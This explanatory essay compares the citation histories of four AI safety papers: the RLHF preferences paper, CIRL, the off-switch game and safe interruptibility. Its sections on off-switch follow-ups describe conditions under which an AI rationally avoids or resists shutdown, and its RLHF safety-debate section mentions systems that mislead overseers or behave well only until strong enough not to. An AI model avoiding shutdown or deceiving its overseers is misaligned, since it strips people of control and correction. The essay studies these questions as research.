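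### The CIRL paper: inverse reinforcement learning and robotics

At first, the most natural readers of the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were researchers working on inferring rewards from behaviour. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, classed it as inverse reinforcement learning, along with most of the other long-term safety papers at the conference, and hoped for more variety the next year. The conference's keywords for the paper were preference learning, game theory and active learning (the study of how a learner should choose what to ask).

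Some later work in this area tries to make CIRL games easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, uses the fact that the human in a CIRL game has full information. The preferences paper also belongs to this group, since Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a special case of CIRL.

CIRL's connection to robotics comes partly from its authors, two of whom, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, are roboticists. One follow-up, "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit", began in 2017 as an internship project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Hadfield-Menell suggested the idea, according to the lead author's retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. CIRL assumes that people know their own reward function, but someone who has never tried durian doesn't know whether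 they like it. "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" therefore models a robot helping a person who is still learning what they want.

This made the problem much harder. In CIRL, the robot needs only a probability distribution over possible rewards, but here it needs a distribution over what the person currently believes about those rewards. The team trained a neural network in simulation to handle this. Reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected the paper in 2018, partly because they couldn't tell what general lessons followed from its toy experiments. It then appeared at a 2019 conference on human–robot interaction, a venue the two professors on the paper liked.

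In the same account, the author writes that, to a large extent, nobody in AI safety has built on the work, and attributes this mainly to assistance games never catching on. This is one person's judgment of one paper, but the author had good reason to look for a more favorable one. The choice of conference can also place a paper in a particular field. "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" is a robotics paper by venue, but its author wrote it with AI alignment in mind.

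Theorists still use CIRL as a general framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. The robot has to learn people's preferences over pairs, each consisting of an available act and a yes-or-no shutdown instruction. The aim is to find conditions under which blocking a shutdown is always a worse choice than some alternative.

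### The off-switch paper: a short line of theory

In a small group of later papers, researchers relax one assumption of the off-switch paper's model and examine whether the robot still defers. The first, by Wängberg and colleagues, grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed particular forms for the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues showed that, whatever those forms are, the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and how likely the human is to judge correctly in each of those cases.

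A robot can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The human overseeing it allows 90 per cent of good actions but stops only 70 per cent of bad ones. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.2, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot defers.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) challenged the assumption that the robot will want to learn. The off-switch theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result on the value of free information, which holds only if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally refuse information, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent can't be sure of doing it.

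Neth also objects that the robot may misread the answer. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice will refuse in the 10 per cent of cases where the hotel is a bad choice. The gain is so small that asking is worse than booking at once if Rob mishears more than about 1.2 per cent of answers.

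This seems a strong objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee, but it is weaker as a prediction because it assumes that AI systems follow a decision rule. Neth accepts that nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to one.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference, gives the human and the AI each some private information, whereas the human in the original off-switch paper knows everything relevant. With this change, the AI's best choice is sometimes to avoid shutdown, even though the human is perfectly rational. Russell co-wrote both papers.

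In one example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files that works either only on the old version of the operating system or only on the new one. The assistant knows which code it has, and the human knows which system is running. If the assistant always asks permission, the human's best rule is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, because new code crashes the old system. But this rule also blocks old code on the old system, where it would have worked. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Garber and colleagues also found that letting the two sides exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer less.

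Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) continue this line in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, the human sends the robot examples of their choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate their tastes before deciding whether to defer. They objected that Wängberg's model oddly treats an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. The human in their model makes mistakes mainly when two options are almost equally good. They confirmed that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, and showed that the human gains nothing by lying to it.

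In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt take a causal approach to the shutdown problem. They distinguish an AI's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from whether the AI and any agents it has created have really shut down. Everitt also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the paper with Wängberg. Russell and Orseau returned to the subject too, so a fair share of the follow-up literature on shutdown comes from people who worked on it at the start. Researchers can study a model in depth this way without producing many citations.

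### The preferences paper: from simulated robots to language models

Christiano and colleagues listed their preprint under machine learning, artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction, so they expected readers outside AI safety from the start. Interest probably came first from reinforcement learning. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, which OpenAI researchers posted in 2019, noted that most work on learning rewards from people had used simulated environments. It was an early step in the move to language models, applying the method to four language tasks, two of them summarisation.

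Roboticists were still reading the paper by Christiano and colleagues in October 2023, when a student in a robot-learning course at the University of Texas at Austin presented it as a way to teach robots complex skills. By contrast, Rifaki's *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, a Stanford list last updated in April 2026, puts the paper third, behind two papers about language models. Both are teaching materials, so they show what people think the paper is for but are little evidence of how often each community cites it.

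The method also suits image generators, because people can choose between two pictures as easily as between two clips of a robot. Most researchers in medicine and the social sciences use finished chatbots and don't train them, so they probably cite the preferences paper mainly as the standard reference for RLHF. In a citation count, a passing mention like this is equal to a citation from a paper that trains its own reward model. Anyone who samples the citing papers should therefore record what each one uses the preferences paper for, as well as its field.

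### Influence that leaves no citation

Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* retold the ideas of the CIRL and off-switch papers for general readers. Garber and colleagues use its line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in their abstract, and Thornley also quotes it. Neth adapts the book's hotel example.

The book may even have reduced the number of citations to the papers. Benavoli and colleagues credit it with introducing the assistance game, which began as CIRL. They also take from it their three starting principles, which restate the idea behind CIRL. *ShutdownMod* also cites the book. An author who wants a single reference for the idea of a machine that is unsure of its goals can cite the book and neither paper. Searching a database for works that cite only the book would give a rough estimate of the citations lost this way.

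Reading groups are harder to trace. One at the University of Cambridge held a session on the off-switch paper, *Corrigibility* and Carey's criticism. According to the session notice, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, researchers disagree about whether inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee corrigibility. The notice for another session in the series, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists the interruptibility paper as reading. The series' organisers hoped that participants would eventually contribute to the field.

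Later accounts can also change a paper's ideas. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell by a foundation that funds his work, credits the off-switch paper with proving that an AI told to maximise its chance of completing a task would tend to disable its switch. It says the only solution is to convince the AI that the human is perfectly rational. The paper's own solution is to make the robot uncertain, which can lead it to defer even to someone who makes mistakes.

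## First explanation: language-model training adopted the preference method

According to the first explanation, the preferences paper has so many citations because companies use its method to train chatbots. A newly trained language model predicts the next word of a text, which doesn't make it good at answering questions. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI adapted the method to turn such models into assistants, and the result was ChatGPT. Other companies then used the method for their own chatbots. Anyone who trains a chatbot this way, measures the results or looks for flaws in them has a reason to cite the paper.

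Chatbot makers had much less use for the other three papers. During training, OpenAI's models wrote one reply at a time and then started afresh, so they had no long task that an interruption could disrupt. A chatbot waits for its user after every reply, so it rarely faces the choice between acting and deferring that the off-switch paper studies. The CIRL paper treats learning what people want as a game, but companies could learn this without solving the game, by paying people to compare answers. Shutdown matters more for AI agents that work alone for hours, but those became common only years later.

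The move from simulated robots to chatbots was slow. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls a prototype from mid-2017 that used an older kind of language model and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but it took until 2019, and the team had to build its own tools for working with large models.

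### From clips to whole answers

That version was *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, who included three authors of the preferences paper. They started with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time, and trained it to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. A labeller saw four possible answers and picked the best. The reward model gave each answer a score r, and the formula for comparing clips grew to cover four options:

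P(labeller picks answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

With only two answers, this is the formula from the preferences paper. If the first of four answers scores 3 and the others score 2 each, the predicted chance that the labeller picks the first is about 48 per cent. The main difference is that the reward model here gives a whole answer a single score, whereas Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards for each moment of a clip.

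Ziegler and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is β × log(p/q), where p is the probability that the tuned model gives to an answer, q is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the penalty's strength. If training makes an answer eight times as likely and β is 0.1, the answer's score falls by about 0.2. The penalty keeps the text coherent and the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model has seen. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a critic's list, repeats Christiano's example of too much optimisation, in which a model that OpenAI had trained to write positive text came to answer every prompt with a description of a wedding party.

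For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences and skipped the irrelevant opening, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". Labellers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Some labellers apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. On the Reddit posts, the labellers chose the same answer as the researchers only 46 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time.

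A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on label quality in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They also went back to having labellers compare two answers at a time. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

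The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on human feedback, to the original posters' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the posters' own about 65 per cent of the time.

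### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request from OpenAI's customers. They trained the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, to imitate. Then contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. The comparison formula applies to each pair of answers in a ranking, so a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. Finally, they trained the language model on new prompts with RL, using the reward model's scores and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model.

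The first stage has no counterpart in the preferences paper, which started from agents that behaved at random. The RL stage is simpler than in 2017, because the model writes one reply and gets one score, whereas a simulated robot has to work out which of many earlier movements led to a good result.

People preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 works better when its prompt includes examples, but even then people preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to use only the text it was given.

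The training took little computing for what it achieved. The two stages that trained the 175-billion-parameter model used about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a technique first developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and cited the preferences paper for it. They contrasted their work with more abstract alignment research, including the 2015 work on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues and DeepMind's gridworlds. Their account is close to the first explanation, and they had adopted the method themselves.

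In November 2022, OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative versions of the model's messages.

### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF requires several large models at once and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the RL. Their method, DPO, follows from the penalty for drifting. With that penalty in place, the best possible tuned model has a known form:

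p(answer) = q(answer) × exp(r/β) / Z

Here p and q are the tuned and original probabilities, as before, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β × log(p/q) + β × log Z. Z is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The comparison formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. If a₁ and a₂ are the values of p/q for two answers, then

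P(person prefers answer 1) = a₁^β / (a₁^β + a₂^β)

If training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, and β is 0.5, the formula gives a 67 per cent chance that a person prefers the first. Training adjusts the language model until these predictions fit people's choices, so the language model also serves as the reward model.

The table shows how the comparison survived each change.

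| Work | What people compare | Score in the formula | How the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | two clips of behaviour | predicted rewards added up over the clip | RL |
| Ziegler and colleagues | four answers | one score for the whole answer | RL with a penalty for drifting |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two summaries | one score for the whole summary | RL with a penalty for drifting |
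| Ouyang and colleagues | four to nine answers, split into pairs | one score for the whole answer | imitation, then RL with a penalty |
| Rafailov and colleagues | two answers | β × log(p/q) | direct fitting to the choices |

DPO did at least as well as RLHF in tests, though the models had no more than 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for RLHF's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54 per cent or 47 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the question. DPO's advantage in quality is therefore small, and its larger advantage is that it is much easier to run.

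In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues cited the preferences paper in three places: as a source for RLHF, as general work on learning from preferences, and as an example of preference-based RL. A citation database counts these as one citation. The mentions give people who use DPO a reason to cite the preferences paper too, even though they train no reward model.

### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

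Training has become much more varied since then, as Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2022 and 2023, the standard recipe was InstructGPT's. In 2024, Meta used a reward model for Llama 3 only to filter answers, then trained on those answers with DPO. Openly published recipes from that year added RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. DeepSeek's R1 made this RL the main part of training in January 2025. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for subjects such as maths and coding, then combining their skills in one model.

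Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several. Lambert (2025) still calls RLHF an important tool for deploying the latest systems in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons are still used because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But good human data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and many new teams use comparisons made by AI models instead. Companies don't publish how much they use human and AI comparisons for their latest models.

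The replacements for human comparisons differ in how much of the preferences paper's method they keep. When an AI model does the comparing, the data still consists of pairs with a preferred answer, and the same formula applies. A maths checker can also produce such pairs by matching a correct answer with a wrong one. But training a model only on whether its answers pass a check requires neither comparisons nor a reward model, so researchers who work only on that kind of training have little reason to cite the preferences paper.

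Researchers still train reward models for tasks that a program can't check. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared plans for repairing damage an AI agent had done on a computer. A reward model learned from their choices, and the system picked the plan with the highest score. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), on scoring answers against lists of criteria, cites Stiennon and colleagues. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), on reward models that write out their evaluations, cites Ziegler and colleagues. These papers show that work from 2019 and 2020 is still cited, but three examples can't show whether the yearly numbers are rising or falling.

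### Why later papers didn't replace it

Once InstructGPT existed, authors could have cited only that paper, but some have cited other work. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT cited Stiennon and colleagues but not the preferences paper. Lambert cites a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others at DeepMind for the idea of training reward models on comparisons. DPO has its own survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which people who use that method could cite.

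Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to research on learning to rank, which search engines use to order their results, but described training agents in simulated environments from human feedback as a related line of research. The comparison formula dates from 1952, so authors who need it could cite many other works.

This objection seems to weaken the explanation only a little. A new reference can add to an old one without replacing it, as when Ouyang and colleagues cited the preferences paper alongside newer work on language models. The preferences paper is also the easiest to remember as the starting point. Christiano and colleagues had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, and in lecture slides from March 2026, Lambert still introduced RLHF by asking which of two backflips was better. But the explanation depends on the habit of citing the original as well as on the method's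 usefulness, because researchers can use a method without citing the first paper about it.

### Whether chatbots needed the preferences paper

Other researchers were working on similar ideas. Ziegler and colleagues noted that, at about the same time, Böhm and colleagues had learned a reward function for news summaries from human ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues had used human feedback for translation in 2018, and Jaques and colleagues had trained dialogue systems on people's reactions, with a similar penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. It is plausible that someone would have combined these pieces without the preferences paper.

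In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also argued that it became increasingly certain that people would have developed RLHF anyway. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, arguing that no other capabilities lab had built its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was already focused on RL and would have done RLHF or something equally good.

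Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether RLHF made ChatGPT succeed. Habryka called it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano gave more weight to the free chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He argued that training on well-written example conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

Two OpenAI models offer a rough test of RLHF's effect, because text-davinci-002 learned from examples and text-davinci-003 had RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that text-davinci-002 had also learned from people's judgements, since its examples were model answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and that the two models may have differed in other ways, such as their training data. Habryka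 later pointed to the alarming behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in early 2023 as apparent evidence of what happens without RLHF, though the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess.

If Christiano is right, the first explanation's claim that chatbots needed the preferences paper is too strong. The weaker claim that chatbot makers used the paper's method is enough to explain the citations, because researchers cite the source of a technique whether or not the same result would have come about without it.

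### The dispute over safety

Christiano worked on RLHF to make progress on harder safety problems. In Christiano's view, the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was to have people evaluate what an AI system does and train the system to do what they rate highly, rather than to write down people's goals formally or define properties such as corrigibility. Christiano expected simple versions of this strategy to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and because a system might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Before 2017, though, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought human feedback was too expensive, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. Showing that it was affordable would give people a reason to work on them.

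Critics reply that RLHF mainly made AI systems more useful and so sped up the race to build dangerous ones. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted an increase of 2 to 5 per cent after learning that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion in 2023. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT, with Christiano guessing one to four weeks and Habryka 8 to 16. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that their own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

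Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF achieved nothing if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it means the case for RLHF depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

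Another worry is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad to people, and some behavior that looks fine is not. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes it easier to create realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers to study. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* adds that RL makes a model more goal-directed than one that only predicts text. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about a survey of the method's weaknesses, describes RLHF as bringing new capabilities but facing many old problems.

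The results for InstructGPT support both sides to some extent. It was more truthful than GPT-3 and, when told to be respectful, produced about 25 per cent less toxic text. But when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. During training, its contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they followed harmful instructions.

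Christiano doesn't treat all work on RLHF as safety research. He wrote that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important way AI systems could fail, and citation counts don't show which projects have such an argument.

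## Second explanation: the preferences paper gave later researchers more to build on

A researcher who wanted to improve on the preferences paper in 2018 could rerun its method, change one part and see whether the scores went up. Papers like that attract follow-ups, and each follow-up cites the original. Researchers are more likely to mention a theorem or a small theoretical model in a sentence without building on it. On this view, the preferences paper would have become the most cited of the four even if nobody had used its method for chatbots, because the other three gave engineers much less to work with.

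A follow-up paper is easiest to write when the original supplies an algorithm that works on large problems, a baseline result to beat, and a measurable goal.

| Paper | Algorithm | Baseline | Measurable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | deep RL with a reward model, on 15 standard tasks | ordinary RL with the true reward | game score or robot's reward |
| CIRL | exact solution for tiny games, approximation for a small grid | expert demonstrations on the grid | reward lost by not knowing the goal |
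| Off-switch | none | none | incentive to defer, calculated from the robot's beliefs |
| Interruptibility | Q-learning as it stands, Sarsa with a small fix | none | behaviour after unlimited learning |

### The preferences paper's tasks and scores

Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games from public collections, and every task had a true reward function. They trained the agent without access to this function, but could use it afterwards to grade the agent and compare its score with that of ordinary RL trained on the true reward.

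The true reward also let researchers run some experiments without people. A program compared the clips and always chose the one with the higher true reward. Its answers cost almost nothing, so a university group with no budget for labellers could work on the problem. On the robotics tasks, the method did slightly better with 1,400 of these answers than ordinary RL did with the true reward. On the Atari games, 5,500 human answers were often about as useful as 3,300 from the program.

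The paper also showed where the method needed work. Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of it, one at a time, and reported the results. For example, asking people about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most led to worse performance on some tasks. They left a better rule for future work, which was to choose clips by how much each answer would improve the reward model. Researchers could also use a different RL algorithm, since the method doesn't depend on a particular one.

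*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) appeared eleven months after the preferences paper's conference. It used the same procedure for learning from clips, but the agent first imitated expert players, and the reward model then trained on both the demonstrations and the comparisons. One stated reason for choosing Atari was that the games' true rewards allow objective grading and faster experiments with simulated preferences. Leike, Legg and Amodei co-wrote both papers, though, so this is better evidence that the method was easy to extend than that outsiders wanted to extend it.

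A working procedure can't be the whole explanation, because earlier papers had one too. The preferences paper followed the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier systems learned tasks with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and relied on hand-chosen features. The method in the preferences paper handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games with no hand-chosen features. Its advantage over earlier work was scale, and it reached that scale just as many other researchers were taking up deep RL.

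### Why the shutdown papers left engineers little to do

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs were good news for safety but left engineers little to build. They showed that Q-learning, one of the most widely used RL algorithms, was already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needed only a small change.

The proofs did leave some problems open. The chance that the agent obeys a stop signal has to rise gradually, for example as 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, an agent on this schedule would still ignore about 7 per cent of stop signals. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether the chance could rise faster without losing the guarantee. They also wanted agents that prepare for interruptions they know about in advance, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, and thought this might need a completely different solution.

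The interruptibility paper has no test environment, and its definition concerns what an agent does after unlimited learning, which no experiment can observe directly. Anyone who wanted to work on the problems it raised therefore had to invent a test first. Leike and colleagues supplied one in 2017 with the off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) based an experiment on that environment to check whether a new way of constructing goals makes an agent accept shutdown. Researchers who use this test have to cite *AI Safety Gridworlds*, but they can easily leave out the interruptibility paper.

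The off-switch paper offers a quantity to improve but no way to measure it in a real system. For a robot whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that

incentive to defer = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the value the robot expects on average, and σ is the standard deviation of its belief, which measures its uncertainty. The term s is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, averaged over the robot's belief. The term c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess.

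Suppose the human never makes mistakes and μ is 1. If σ is also 1, the robot's incentive to defer is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. If σ is 2, it is 0.70 − 0.31, or about 0.40, so doubling the robot's uncertainty makes the incentive almost five times as large. To raise this incentive in a trained neural network, an engineer would have to know what probabilities the network assigns to the possible values of its own actions, and the paper gives no method for finding them.

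Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple and compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game used to represent many real conflicts. In their model, the robot makes one decision and the game ends. They left sequences of decisions to future work, and the papers that built on the model, such as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, have mostly been theoretical too.

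### The cost of solving a CIRL game

The CIRL paper came closer to giving engineers something to use, because existing software could in principle solve the POMDP version of the game. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that this version had a much larger set of actions. Its single decision-maker is a coordinator who doesn't know the human's goal, so at every step it has to give the human a rule that says what to do for each possible goal.

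If the human has 3 possible actions and there are 2 possible goals, there are 3 × 3 = 9 rules that assign an action to each goal. With 6 possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729. The coordinator also chooses one of the robot's 3 actions, which makes 2,187 options at every step. Each extra goal triples the number, so finding exact solutions soon takes too much computation.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a way round this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used a cooking game in which a human and a robot add ingredients to a meal, and only the human knows the recipe. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already calculated how the robot will respond to anything the human does. Because the human also knows the recipe, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly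 and ignore all the other rules. It then has only the robot's 3 actions to choose from, and Malik and colleagues proved that the solution is still optimal.

The table shows how long each method took with two ingredients, where each player can add either one or do nothing.

| Possible recipes | Options per step, old method | Time, old method | Options per step, new method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
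| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 3 | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 3 | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 3 | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | ran out of memory | 3 | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 3 | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the old one failed to finish within two hours.

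The faster method let Malik and colleagues see what good play looks like. In one game, the human wants either soup or a sandwich, and only the soup needs tomatoes. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes straight away. One who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, and the robot infers this because someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. The pair made the right meal every time, while a robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning got it wrong up to half the time. The new method also works when the human makes mistakes, as long as the planner knows how the human's choices depend on the value of each action. But these were cooking games with a handful of recipes, and Malik and colleagues wrote that they were far from solving the problem in the real world.

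The next big step came seven years later, when Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. They wrote that so few people had studied assistance games as a way to train AI assistants because planning under uncertainty about a person's goal takes too much computing, and because the assistant needs a realistic model of how people will respond to it, which RLHF doesn't need.

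Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their own algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses these predictions to plan. They tested the assistants with a simulated player that had learned to imitate people.

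| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with extra help in training | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had only learned by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When a player removed a misplaced block or two, the assistant often worked out the mistake and removed the others. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they said was hard to apply here. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and it is hard to say whether a step left is better than a step up. The results show that assistance games can work on a large problem, but not that they beat RLHF, which the preferences paper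 made popular.

There is also a theoretical limit on what efficient algorithms can achieve in assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, and the assistant then responds. With 10 possible goals and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms avoid checking them all and, over many rounds, earn at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

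All three of these papers came from Berkeley, with Stuart Russell as a co-author. Much of the work of making CIRL usable has therefore stayed close to the people who proposed it, as the second explanation would lead us to expect. By contrast, a researcher could extend the preferences method with standard software and a few days of computing. The two papers' citation records also aren't independent, because even research on replacing RLHF adds to the preferences paper's citations. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, cited it when they described RLHF.

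### What the NIPS reviewers thought

NIPS published the reviews of the papers it accepted, so we can see what experts thought of the two NIPS papers before either had a citation record. For the CIRL paper, NIPS (2016) posted four reviews. The first reviewer thought real experiments were important and wasn't convinced that the model would be useful in practice. The second liked the general framework but found the theoretical results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs hand-wavy. The third didn't find the theory particularly deep, and wrote that the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the model was. The fourth doubted its novelty and technical quality, and thought the proof of the main theorem was either wrong or unclear.

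The fourth reviewer's complaint about the theorem seems to have been about presentation, since Malik and colleagues later used the same reduction as their starting point. The request for real experiments took longer to meet. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study, but it was nine years before *AssistanceZero* tested an assistance game of that size with real people.

In the three reviews of the preferences paper posted by NIPS (2017), one reviewer called it a trivial extension of earlier methods, and another found its contributions "rather incremental". The third noted that it had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended accepting it because the problem was important and the experiments were well conducted. The reviewer also expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community".

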